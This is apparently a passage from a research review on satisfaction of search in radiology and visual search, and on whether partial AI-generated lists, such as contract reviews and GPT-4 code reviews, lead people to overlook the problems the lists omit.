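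*How did I miss that?* also reports an experiment that did not find strong evidence of the effect. People searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. They missed 35 percent of the category targets and 4 percent of the specific ones, but finding a specific object did not make them more likely to miss a category target.

Most published papers lack the details needed to recalculate their results. The 1990 nodule test avoids this problem because Berbaum and colleagues counted every case, including those where readers missed the nodule. Some later radiology studies may have it. In one, the effect was significant only after the researchers dropped the 15 percent of cases where readers had not reported the added abnormality.

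*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that the effect is real. The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, because finding a camouflaged shape in a cluttered scene resembles reading an X-ray more than picking out a T does. Each scene contained a fairly clear face, a faint face, both or neither. They made matching versions of the scenes, as in the 2019 experiment, and also applied the correction by Becker and colleagues.

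| Participants | Faint face alone | Expected after finding the clear face | Observed after finding the clear face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people with no radiology training | 58.3% | 55.4% | 46.2% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 66.3% | 47.4% |

After the correction, finding the clear face lowered detection of the faint one by about 9 percentage points for untrained people and 19 for radiologists. The radiologists' figure is less certain because each of them saw only six scenes with two faces. Still, their experience with medical images did not protect them from the effect in this task.

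### Do people stop early?

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), Berbaum and colleagues tested whether ten readers ended their search early because finding one abnormality had satisfied them. Adding a nodule to the images again made the readers miss more of the original abnormalities, but they spent about as long on images with the nodule as on images without it. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites work by Berbaum's group as showing that the early-stopping explanation is wrong, and notes that the name "satisfaction of search" stuck anyway.

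*Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (Samuel, Kundel and colleagues, 1995) found shorter search times when an image had more than one abnormality. But the eight radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80 percent of trials.

Total time is a poor test of whether readers cut their search short, because it includes time spent examining and reporting the first find. Hollingworth and colleagues describe a 2013 study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent on average 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others, but their total time did not change significantly. Most of the readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

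In the forest experiment, untrained participants who missed a faint face searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up when it was the only face in the scene, and 12.8 seconds when they had found a clear face as well. Hollingworth and colleagues excluded the time these participants spent reporting the clear face. For the radiologists, the averages were 31.9 and 21.2 seconds, but the second average includes reporting time, so their search time fell by more than the 10.7-second difference.

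The researchers also measured persistence, which was how long each untrained participant kept searching after reporting the face in scenes with only a clear face. This ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. The more persistent participants found more faint faces in the two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54). They also showed a smaller satisfaction of search effect, but this correlation was weaker (−0.32). Persistence therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the size of the effect, though a score based on 12 scenes of each kind is noisy and may hide a stronger link.

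An earlier experiment with simple displays found the same link, even after the researchers allowed for how well each person could sustain attention. All of this evidence is correlational. Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that early stopping is a substantial cause of the effect, but they did not test this more directly by making some people search longer than others.

Stopping sooner after a find may also be reasonable. Each untrained participant saw 60 scenes, of which 12 had two faces, 36 had one and 12 had none. Once a participant had found a clear face, there was about a one in three chance that the scene held another, compared with about a one in two chance that it held a face when a quick look had found nothing. A participant who noticed these proportions would have good reason to stop searching sooner after a find, and would miss more second faces as a result.

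Expectations do seem to matter. In a 2019 experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people who had just found a target whether they expected another. Those who tended to expect another searched for longer and were less likely to miss a second target.

Changing people's expectations has had a less clear result. *Great expectations* used small differences in instructions to create a low-expectation group and a high-expectation group. The low-expectation group found both targets in 56 percent of two-target displays and the high-expectation group in 53 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measured satisfaction of search effect did differ between the groups, because it also depends on how often people find a target that appears alone. The effect can therefore seem to grow or shrink even when people are no better or worse at finding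 both targets.

### Looking at a target without recognizing it

Early stopping can explain a miss only if the person had not yet looked at the target, or had not looked at it properly. Researchers can check this with cameras that track the eyes. They usually sort misses into three kinds:

- In a search error, the person never looks directly at the target.
- In a recognition error, the person looks at it too briefly to recognize it. Taylor gives the cutoff as 0.48 seconds.
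- In a decision error, the person looks at it for longer than that but fails to recognize it or dismisses it.

In the chest X-ray study by Samuel and colleagues, the radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. The simulated nodules were harder to see than the other abnormalities. Radiologists found fewer nodules on images that had another abnormality than on otherwise normal images, but the nodules did not make them miss the other abnormalities. They had often looked at a missed nodule for a long time if the image was otherwise normal, but not if it had another abnormality. Samuel and colleagues concluded that an obvious abnormality captures attention and makes a subtle one easier to overlook.

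Berbaum and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), tracking the eyes of 20 radiologists as they read ten chest images with and without a simulated nodule. The radiologists detected fewer of the original abnormalities when the nodule was present, but looked at them for just as long. In these two chest studies, then, readers mostly missed things they had looked at. Stopping early cannot be the main reason for such misses, although a hurried reader may also spend less time on each spot.

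Other types of images may produce different errors. Doctors sometimes use a contrast dye to make parts of the abdomen stand out on an X-ray. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* that radiologists report fewer abnormalities outside the intestines when the dye is used. Adamo and colleagues cite researchers who suspected that the bright areas draw radiologists' attention, so the dimmer areas go unsearched.

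When people searched simple displays of letters, they never looked directly at about half of the targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from chest X-rays. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas the letters can be anywhere on the screen. A T is also easy to recognize once you look at it, but a faint shadow on an X-ray can resemble normal anatomy even when you look directly at it.

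The line between recognition and decision errors is less reliable, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum and colleagues asked 20 readers to say aloud which features they were considering as they read 58 chest X-rays. By this measure, readers had consciously dismissed fewer of the abnormalities they missed than gaze times had suggested. Talking also seems to have changed how the readers searched, since the satisfaction of search effect shrank.

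### Are people looking for more of the same?

A second explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding one target prepares people to find others like it. A radiologist who has just found a fracture may start looking for more fractures and pass over a tumor.

The evidence from radiology is indirect. In a study of patients with several injuries, readers missed fewer second fractures when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. But the study grouped the fractures by severity, and two minor fractures do not necessarily look alike.

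Biggs and colleagues tested similarity more directly in a simulated airport baggage check with close to 100 kinds of prohibited items. They compared pairs that were identical, the same color or from the same category with pairs that were not. People missed fewer second items when the two were similar, and the improvement was largest when they were identical, such as two pistols. *How did I miss that?* reports a result in the same direction, with people slightly better than expected at finding a second category target after a first.

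Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people still missed some second items that were identical to the first. Fleck and colleagues also found the effect when both Ts were faint. Becker and colleagues used their T and O experiments to test whether finding one letter draws attention away from the other. After they corrected the calculation, finding either letter had no measurable effect on finding the other.

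### Does the first target use up attention or memory?

A third explanation, resource depletion, is that people keep the first target in mind, which leaves less attention or working memory for the rest of the search. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once.

In 2013, Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the screen as soon as a person found it. People then missed fewer second targets than when the first one stayed in view. Cain and Mitroff suggest this is because people no longer had to remember where the first target was or that they had already counted it. The bias that Becker and colleagues identified is unlikely to explain this result, because removing a target after it was found could not affect which target people found first.

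In a follow-up, the search ended as soon as people found one of two targets. A few trials later, they saw the same display without that target and found the remaining one as often as they found any single target. This shows that the second target was not unusually hard to see. It is weaker evidence about memory, because people began the new search with nothing found and no reason to stop early.

Other experiments suggest that limits on attention contribute to satisfaction of search. For roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after people notice one target, they are worse at noticing another, a lapse known as the attentional blink. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people often missed a second T if their eyes landed on it within that time. People with longer attentional blinks also missed more second targets. In another experiment, surrounding a T with distractors made it harder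 to find only when people had already found a first T.

The attentional blink can explain only some misses, because it ends within half a second and people in the forest experiment kept searching for much longer. Many of these studies also used the biased calculation. Becker and colleagues warn that comparing groups or conditions does not remove the bias, because its size depends on how often people find each target alone and which one they find first. The experiment with removed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the comparisons between people.

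Resource depletion also lacks a detailed mechanism. Adamo and colleagues point out that the theory does not specify why a target someone has already found and reported should keep using up attention or memory.

### Attentional template theory

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues propose a mechanism that could explain all three sets of findings. It involves the attentional template, a mental representation of what a person is looking for. Before a search begins, people can keep the template in long-term memory, where it takes up little working memory. Finding the first target brings that target into working memory as the new template.

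According to the theory, the template guides attention toward similar targets, so people are more likely to miss different ones, and it occupies working memory that they need to recognize anything else. As the template fades from working memory, the search should recover, which would explain why people who search for longer find more second targets.

The theory predicts that people who have just found one target will be better at spotting similar targets than different ones, and that this gap will close as they keep searching. It also predicts that people whose brains show a stronger electrical response to the first target will be more likely to miss the second. Adamo and colleagues themselves describe the theory as largely untested. The null result from Becker and colleagues counts against it, at least for easily distinguished letters.

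Hollingworth and colleagues note that early stopping plays no significant part in the theory, though their results suggest that it should. A fading template could explain why persistent people find more faint faces, but it doesn't explain why people give up several seconds sooner after finding a clear one. The researchers expect that early stopping, similarity and limited attention all contribute, in proportions that depend on the task. Their faint faces were hard to find and participants had a time limit, both of which encourage people to stop. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell how many missed faces people had never looked at and how many they had looked at but not recognized.

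## Does reading a partial AI list work like finding a first abnormality?

Comparing an AI answer to a radiologist's first find assumes that someone has found something, that more remains, and that the find makes the rest harder to notice. The first assumption only loosely fits the contract example, in which the AI names six problems and the owner misses the other four. Satisfaction of search is also weaker evidence for the third assumption than it seems.

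### Testing the premises

A radiologist who finds the broken rib has usually looked over part of the image by then, whereas the contract's owner may read about the problems the AI found without having read any of the contract. But reading a list takes less effort than picking a faint shape out of a cluttered image, so it should leave the owner more attention for the rest of the contract.

Another difference is that researchers in the 1990 nodule test added something to the X-ray, while the contract has the same ten problems whether or not the owner sees an AI list. The equivalent radiology test would show the same X-ray with and without a note pointing out the rib. A large satisfaction of search effect therefore doesn't imply any particular amount of displacement, the effect of getting help with the same material.

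The second premise, that more remains, holds at least as well for AI answers as for X-rays, since tools that make few false claims can still miss a lot. The reader's difficulty is knowing how much remains. Suppose contracts vary widely in how many problems they have, and the AI finds about the same share, r, of the problems in each. A reply that names k problems then leaves out, on average, about

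k(1 − r) / r

With r at 0.6, a reply that names three problems leaves out about two, and one that names twelve leaves out about eight. A long list is a sign of a badly drafted contract and so a reason to keep looking, but readers may well take it as a sign of a thorough review.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tested the third premise only indirectly, so that premise still needs its own evidence from people who read a correct but partial list.

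### Deciding to start looking

Radiologists are already searching when they find a first abnormality, so they can continue without deciding to. Adamo and colleagues describe a 2013 eye-tracking experiment in which people rarely stopped as soon as they found a first target, but went on to look at other items in the display. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answer may not have begun a search. To look for omissions, they have to start one by opening the contract or a page of search results.

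An X-ray or a contract has a fixed extent, but someone searching the open web has to decide when to stop. Stopping early is only part of why people miss abnormalities in images, but it could easily be the main reason they miss what an AI answer leaves out.

The other explanations from radiology transfer less well. A half-second lapse of attention cannot explain why someone overlooks a clause ten minutes after reading a list. The owner also doesn't have to remember the six named problems, because they are on the screen. It is more plausible that people look for more of the same. An owner who has read about six drafting slips might search the contract for others and miss an unlimited promise to cover losses.

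### Why readers take a list as complete

In the 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice described the assumptions that let people understand more than a speaker says. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is that a speaker should give as much information as the conversation requires. If you ask a colleague which guests can't eat nuts and the answer is "Ana and Tom", you will probably serve nuts to everyone else. Your colleague never said the other guests could eat them, but you inferred it because a helpful person would have mentioned a third guest if they knew of one.

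This inference is sound only if the speaker is trying to help and knows the whole answer. A good lawyer who lists six problems in a contract usually meets both conditions. An AI system with a recall of 60 percent doesn't meet the second, but its reply may be as fluent and orderly as the lawyer's. A speaker can cancel the inference by adding "but I haven't asked everyone".

The owner of the contract asked a question and can reasonably expect the answer to cover it. A radiologist who sees a broken rib on an X-ray has no similar reason to think that the image contains nothing else, because nobody chose to show the rib and leave out the tumor.

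### Fault trees with missing branches

Even readers who know that a list is partial may not allow for what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. College students saw a fault tree, a diagram that divided the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

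People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The researchers also gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" with the pruned tree |
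|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the first pruned tree, students moved only about 16 percent of the missing share into "other" and gave most of it to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps, but by the same calculation they moved about 41 percent. The difference between students and mechanics is uncertain because the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people combined. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports the difference with an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

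In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged that a car was less likely to fail to start at all. People simply spreading 100 points over whatever boxes they saw could explain part of the earlier result, but not this lower estimate. The owner of the contract could make the same mistake and conclude from a short list that the contract is fairly safe.

The results of these experiments suggest that readers of a partial list will underestimate how much is missing, which gives them less reason to search. The results don't show that readers who do search will find less, because no participant had to search for the missing causes.

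### Feeling informed with half the facts

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise an imaginary school that was running out of water on whether to merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

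People given about half the information found it as adequate as the control group found the full article, and felt just as competent to decide. In the control group, 55 percent recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. People with partial information were also more confident in their advice, scoring 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for the control group.

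Half of the people with partial information then read the missing arguments. The researchers expected them to stick to their first opinion more than they did. Overall, their recommendations became indistinguishable from the control group's, and their confidence fell to 67. People can therefore correct a one-sided view of an unfamiliar topic if they see the missing facts.

Gehlbach and colleagues had found similar results in an earlier experiment. They acknowledge that participants had no way of knowing about the missing arguments, which makes the result less surprising. Readers of an AI answer are in the same position, so the experiment is a fair model of their situation. Participants felt well informed but still had some interest in learning more. On average, they rated their curiosity to read a second article at about 70 out of 100, though this doesn't show whether they would have looked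 for one.

### When some items block others

A partial list could also interfere with memory. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka reported six experiments on what researchers now call part-list cuing. In the first, people studied a list of words, and those who then received half the words as hints recalled fewer of the other words than people who had no hints. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 109 samples with 5,605 people and found a robust, medium-sized loss in recall. The loss did not depend significantly on how many words people got as hints or how long they had to recall the rest.

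Psychologists have proposed several causes. The hint words may keep coming to mind and block the others, or the mind may suppress the others while it retrieves the hints. The hints may also disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the list. Each of these causes could affect someone who reads six contract problems and then tries to think of more.

However, the experiments mostly test words that people studied a few minutes earlier, while a contract's owner relies on general knowledge. The evidence on general knowledge is mixed. Pepe and colleagues describe one study in which hints made it harder to recall celebrities' names but had no significant effect on recalling US states, and another in which hints impaired recall of the states. In a third study, of categories such as planets and Pixar films, hints hurt recall in some categories and helped in others.

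The effect of hints also depends on how long ago people learned the material. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *Part-List Cuing Can Impair, Improve, or Not Influence Recall Performance*, cite an experiment in which hints impaired recall a few minutes after people had studied a list of unrelated words but improved it after 48 hours. They attribute the improvement to the hints helping people recover the setting in which they learned the words. Most people learned what they know about contracts long ago, so an AI list might help their recall as easily as impair it.

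The owner can also read the contract, so they don't have to remember every possible problem. That probably weakens the effect but may not remove it, because a few experiments found that hints made people worse at recognizing studied words, not just at recalling them.

The timing of the hints could matter for AI tools. In *Self-paced part-list cuing*, Wallner and Bäuml (2021) had 144 students study 24 nouns, then gave them two minutes to recall 12 of them from their first letters. One group saw the other 12 nouns at the start, another could view them whenever they liked, and a third never saw them.

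| Hints | Words recalled, first experiment | Words recalled, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| At the start | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| When the student chose | 46.9% | 52.5% |

In the first experiment, students who could choose when to see the hints waited an average of 50 seconds. By then they had probably recalled most of what they would recall, since a separate group without hints reached 43 percent after one minute and only 49 percent after two. Wallner and Bäuml found the same pattern with 144 other students who could call up the hints in three smaller batches. Late hints did no measurable harm but didn't improve recall either. A late AI list is still useful because the issues it names count toward the result, unlike the hint words in a memory experiment.

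### How people decide they have enough

Researchers who study web searches describe stopping as a choice that follows a rule. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, define five such rules:

- Mental list: people stop when they have covered a checklist they made beforehand.
- Single criterion: they stop when they have searched for the one thing that matters to them.
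- Magnitude threshold: they stop when they have an amount of information that feels like enough.
- Difference threshold: they stop when new information no longer adds anything.
- Representational stability: they stop when their overall picture of the situation no longer changes.

In 2007 Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe had 115 students search the web for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, and asked them why they stopped. For both the television and the job, 55 percent gave reasons that fitted the mental list rule. For the map, the most common rule was the magnitude threshold, at 49 percent. When Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment with 124 students, the same rules were the most common, at 54 percent for the television, 50 percent for the job and 57 percent for the map.

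The broad pattern replicated, but 6 of the 18 comparisons between individual rules came out differently. More than half of the students who began the repeat study did not give usable answers, and the three people who classified the answers agreed only moderately well before they discussed their differences. Both studies also rely on participants' own accounts of why they stopped.

An AI list could affect each rule differently. People who start with their own checklist will notice if the reply has nothing on renewal terms. People without one may adopt the AI's list and stop searching when they reach the end of it. In an unfamiliar task, people tend to stop once they have "enough", and six well-explained problems may feel like enough. Someone who searches until new information adds nothing might ask a second chatbot, get the same six problems and conclude that there are no others.

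### Predictions that separate the explanations

Any of these explanations could account for the same missed clause, but they predict different results if a designer changes the list. The table shows how each one predicts the changes would affect the reader's search for omitted issues, compared with seeing the original list first and without a warning.

| Explanation | Shorter list | General warning that the list is incomplete | List shown after the reader's own search |
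|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping after a find | Little change | Longer search, if readers expect to find more | No loss |
| Neglect of missing branches | Little change, because the list seems nearly as complete | Little change | Smaller loss, because readers have thought of other categories |
| Part-list cuing | About the same loss | No change | Little or no loss |
| Illusion of information adequacy | Little change, because the information seems as adequate | Longer search, if readers ask what is missing | Smaller loss, because readers have more to compare |
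| Magnitude threshold | Longer search | Longer search, if "enough" now means more | No loss |
| Implied completeness | Little change | Much longer search | Smaller loss |

Every explanation in the table predicts that showing the list last will help. That makes it a poor way to tell the explanations apart, but a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know which one is right. Shortening the list would mainly test whether people stop when they have read a certain amount.

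Warning readers that the list is incomplete is the best way to tell these explanations apart. The warning should make a large difference if readers stop because they took the list as complete, but none if the named issues keep them from remembering others. The fault tree experiments suggest that a general warning will do little, because the instructions contained one and people still moved only part of the omitted branches' share to "other".

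Specific warnings may work better. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that alerting people to missing information makes them less likely to ignore it. For example, "This review did not cover renewal or liability" would alert readers to two missing topics. But the AI system or its developer would have to know what the review had left out, and AI systems are bad at detecting their own omissions.

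Early stopping is the part of satisfaction of search most likely to apply to AI lists. Its effect may be stronger there because someone given a list still has to start their own search, whereas a radiologist who finds a first abnormality is already searching. The explanations based on attention and working memory are still only an analogy. To show that they apply, an experiment would have to find that people given a partial list miss more of the issues it omits than people without a list, even when both groups read the whole document equally carefully.

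## When an AI code review names some problems, do reviewers find the rest?

In code review, programmers read a colleague's change to a program before it goes into use and comment on anything they think is wrong. They look for bugs and for anything that would make the code hard to maintain, such as confusing structure or misleading documentation.

Code review is a good place to look for displacement because researchers can plant problems in a program and count how many of them reviewers find with and without an AI review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such an experiment with 29 developers who averaged 11.4 years of programming experience.

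### A partial review, a complete one and none

The researchers used six small programs, including a stopwatch and a to-do list, each written in both Java and Python. They planted 48 issues across the 12 versions, with one to seven in each. Some were bugs, but most were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match what the program did.

Developers reviewed the programs under three conditions. In one, they had no AI review. In another, the code editor already contained comments from GPT-4, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. In the third, the comments named every planted issue. The researchers wrote these comments and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that an AI had produced them. Some developers did not finish all their reviews, so the researchers analyzed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each condition covered the same programs.

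| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
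| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89 percent of the issues that GPT-4 named. (The averages in the table give 81 percent, probably because the 89 percent figure averages the percentages from individual reviews.) They added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that developers found unaided. GPT-4 had already named some of the issues they would have found, so the gap alone does not mean they searched less.

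The lines they commented on are better evidence. A typical review covered about as many lines in each condition, but together the 24 reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 23 percent fewer distinct lines than the unaided reviews. Some overlap was inevitable because everyone reviewing a given program started with the same comments, but the total should not have fallen if developers had kept those comments and also searched as widely as usual. They seem to have concentrated on the places GPT-4 had marked. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not track where developers looked, and a single comment can cover many lines.

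Two developers from outside the study rated how serious the issues were, from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 named averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments suggested that a method might benefit from more explanation, although its code was fairly clear. GPT-4 missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

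With GPT-4's help, developers reported more minor issues but neither more nor fewer serious ones. The paper's conclusion that AI reviews lead to "less severe issues being identified" is easy to misread as meaning that developers found fewer severe issues.

Developers with an AI review took longer on average, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. They showed no sign of finishing early, though their total time includes reading and checking the AI's comments. Confidence did not differ significantly either. GPT-4's reviews named an average of 42 percent of the planted issues, yet developers were almost as confident after starting from a GPT-4 review as after starting from a complete list.

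### How much displacement was there?

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how many issues developers found beyond those GPT-4 named. GPT-4 named 42 percent of the planted issues, and developers found 50 percent in all. If developers kept every issue GPT-4 named, the other 8 percentage points came from the 58 percent it omitted, which means they found about 14 percent of the omitted issues.

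To calculate displacement, we also need to know how often unaided developers found those same issues. They found 50 percent of the planted issues overall, but Tufano and colleagues do not report separate rates for the issues GPT-4 named and the ones it omitted, and the displacement estimate depends heavily on that breakdown.

| If unaided developers found this share of the issues GPT-4 named | They found this share of the omitted issues | Displacement |
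|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

GPT-4 probably named the easier issues, which would make the lower rows more likely. If developers kept only 89 percent of the planted issues that GPT-4 named, each displacement figure would fall by about 0.08, and the last one would disappear. The estimate also combines an average for GPT-4 with medians for the developers. The researchers have released their data, so someone could work out the missing split.

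Even the finding of no overall difference is imprecise. After adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, Tufano and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged. But the standard error they report implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about half the odds to about double. If unaided developers find 50 percent of issues, developers with GPT-4 could find between about 33 and 66 percent. They acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small.

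The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, and GPT-4, now an old model, reviewed them from a one-sentence prompt. Current models can explore a whole project and run tests, but Shen and colleagues found that they still accept many faulty changes.

### One comment from a colleague

An older experiment did measure whether reviewers found the issues that a partial review left out, though the review was a single comment that appeared to come from a human colleague. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes, each with three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Some developers saw a comment that pointed out one of those two, which left them to find the other and the bug of a different type.

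In the first code change, the comment was about a crash that occurs when the program receives an empty value, which reviewers rarely check for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who saw no comment. The other bug made the program return a wrong result, and 14 developers in each group found it.

For the wrong-result bug, that is a displacement of about 0.16, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.275). For the two omitted bugs together, developers found 64 percent with the comment and 47 percent without it, so the partial review helped them find more of the bugs it left out. In the second code change, the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it made no significant difference to how often they found either omitted bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments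 remind reviewers of things they would otherwise overlook and do not distract them from the rest.

This fits the idea that people who have found one problem look for more of the same. It doesn't rule out that AI reviews cause reviewers to miss more problems than a colleague's comment does. A list of nine issues from a tool that has read the whole program might suggest that the tool has checked everything, while one comment from a colleague does not suggest this.

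If reviewers do look for more problems like the ones an AI tool names, the kind of problem it names could matter as much as the number. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that the tool often missed serious security flaws, such as ones that let an attacker send commands to a database, and commented mostly on coding style and typos. No experiment on security or contract review seems to have compared how many unflagged problems people find with and without an AI's list. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a recent literature review that describes collaboration between people and AI in code review as understudied.

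### Code that carries an AI label

Reviewers might also check code less carefully when AI wrote it, even if no AI has reviewed it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some sections to an invented AI tool. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others.

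Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. For a complex section of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since people make shorter jumps when they read closely. The label did not change this distance. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data showed only that they had spent more time on it.

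So the label did not lower scrutiny, but the study did not measure whether participants found more faults. The label was highlighted and included the supposed instructions to the AI, which gave participants something extra to compare with the code. The main comparison covers only the sections that could carry a label, so it does not show whether participants paid less attention to the rest of the file.

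A much larger experiment at Microsoft also found no sign that engineers review code less carefully when told its author used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 engineers review four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels that described the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings or on how many comments they wrote, but they rated the same code lower when the label described its author as junior. Some engineers may have missed the AI label because it was not prominent.

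Both experiments concern trust in AI as an author of code. Someone who is wary of AI-written code may still assume that an AI reviewer has found all the problems in it.

### AI review in everyday work

Outside experiments, nobody has a full list of the problems in a code change, so field studies measure comments and time instead of missed issues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review in the projects of 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organizations. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes.

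People may be reading less carefully, but it's also possible that AI reviewers have made some human comments unnecessary, or that AI-written changes use more lines to do the same work. Comments fell on the other changes too, which suggests a broader cause as well, such as heavier workloads or AI use that left no trace.

Developers seem less willing to accept AI comments in everyday work than in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites evidence that about 60 to 70 percent of AI review comments remain unresolved. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools and found that the tools varied widely in how often their comments led to changes. These figures are not directly comparable with the 89 percent in the experiment, because acting on a comment takes effort and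 keeping it in a review does not. Developers who ignore most of a tool's comments may also be less likely to assume that it has found every problem.

AI comments give people more to check. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a company study of 4,335 code changes in which changes took longer on average to close with automated review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta of an AI tool that proposed fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the proposed fixes, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The delay went away when Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author. Neither study measured whether people searched the rest of the code less because they spent time on the AI's output.

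Developers may also prefer to see the AI's review first, which is more likely to narrow their search. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) gave developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar two versions of an AI assistant, one that provided a review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers preferred the upfront review overall, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

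### Do AI and human reviewers find different problems?

Little is lost when a reviewer stops looking if the AI has already found the problems a person would find. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) measured this overlap by asking GPT-4 Turbo to review files from open-source projects on which human reviewers had made 447 suggestions. It made only 10 percent of those suggestions, and a smaller share when given more of the surrounding code.

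GPT-4 Turbo also made 1,189 comments that matched no human suggestion. The researchers checked a sample and judged about 40 percent of them meaningful, suggesting roughly 475 in total. The model therefore made about as many worthwhile points as the human reviewers had, but almost all of them were different. A reviewer who read the model's list and looked no further would have gained many useful comments but missed most of the suggestions they would have made themselves.

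Newer AI reviewers also concentrate on certain kinds of issue. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95 percent of the AI comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. Human reviewers commented on more topics, including testing and whether they understood the change, and used reviews to share knowledge.

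Studies of scientific peer review provide a better comparison, because they also measure how much human reviewers' criticisms overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Scientists in the relevant fields rated 2,960 criticisms. Another AI model then judged which criticisms made the same point, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

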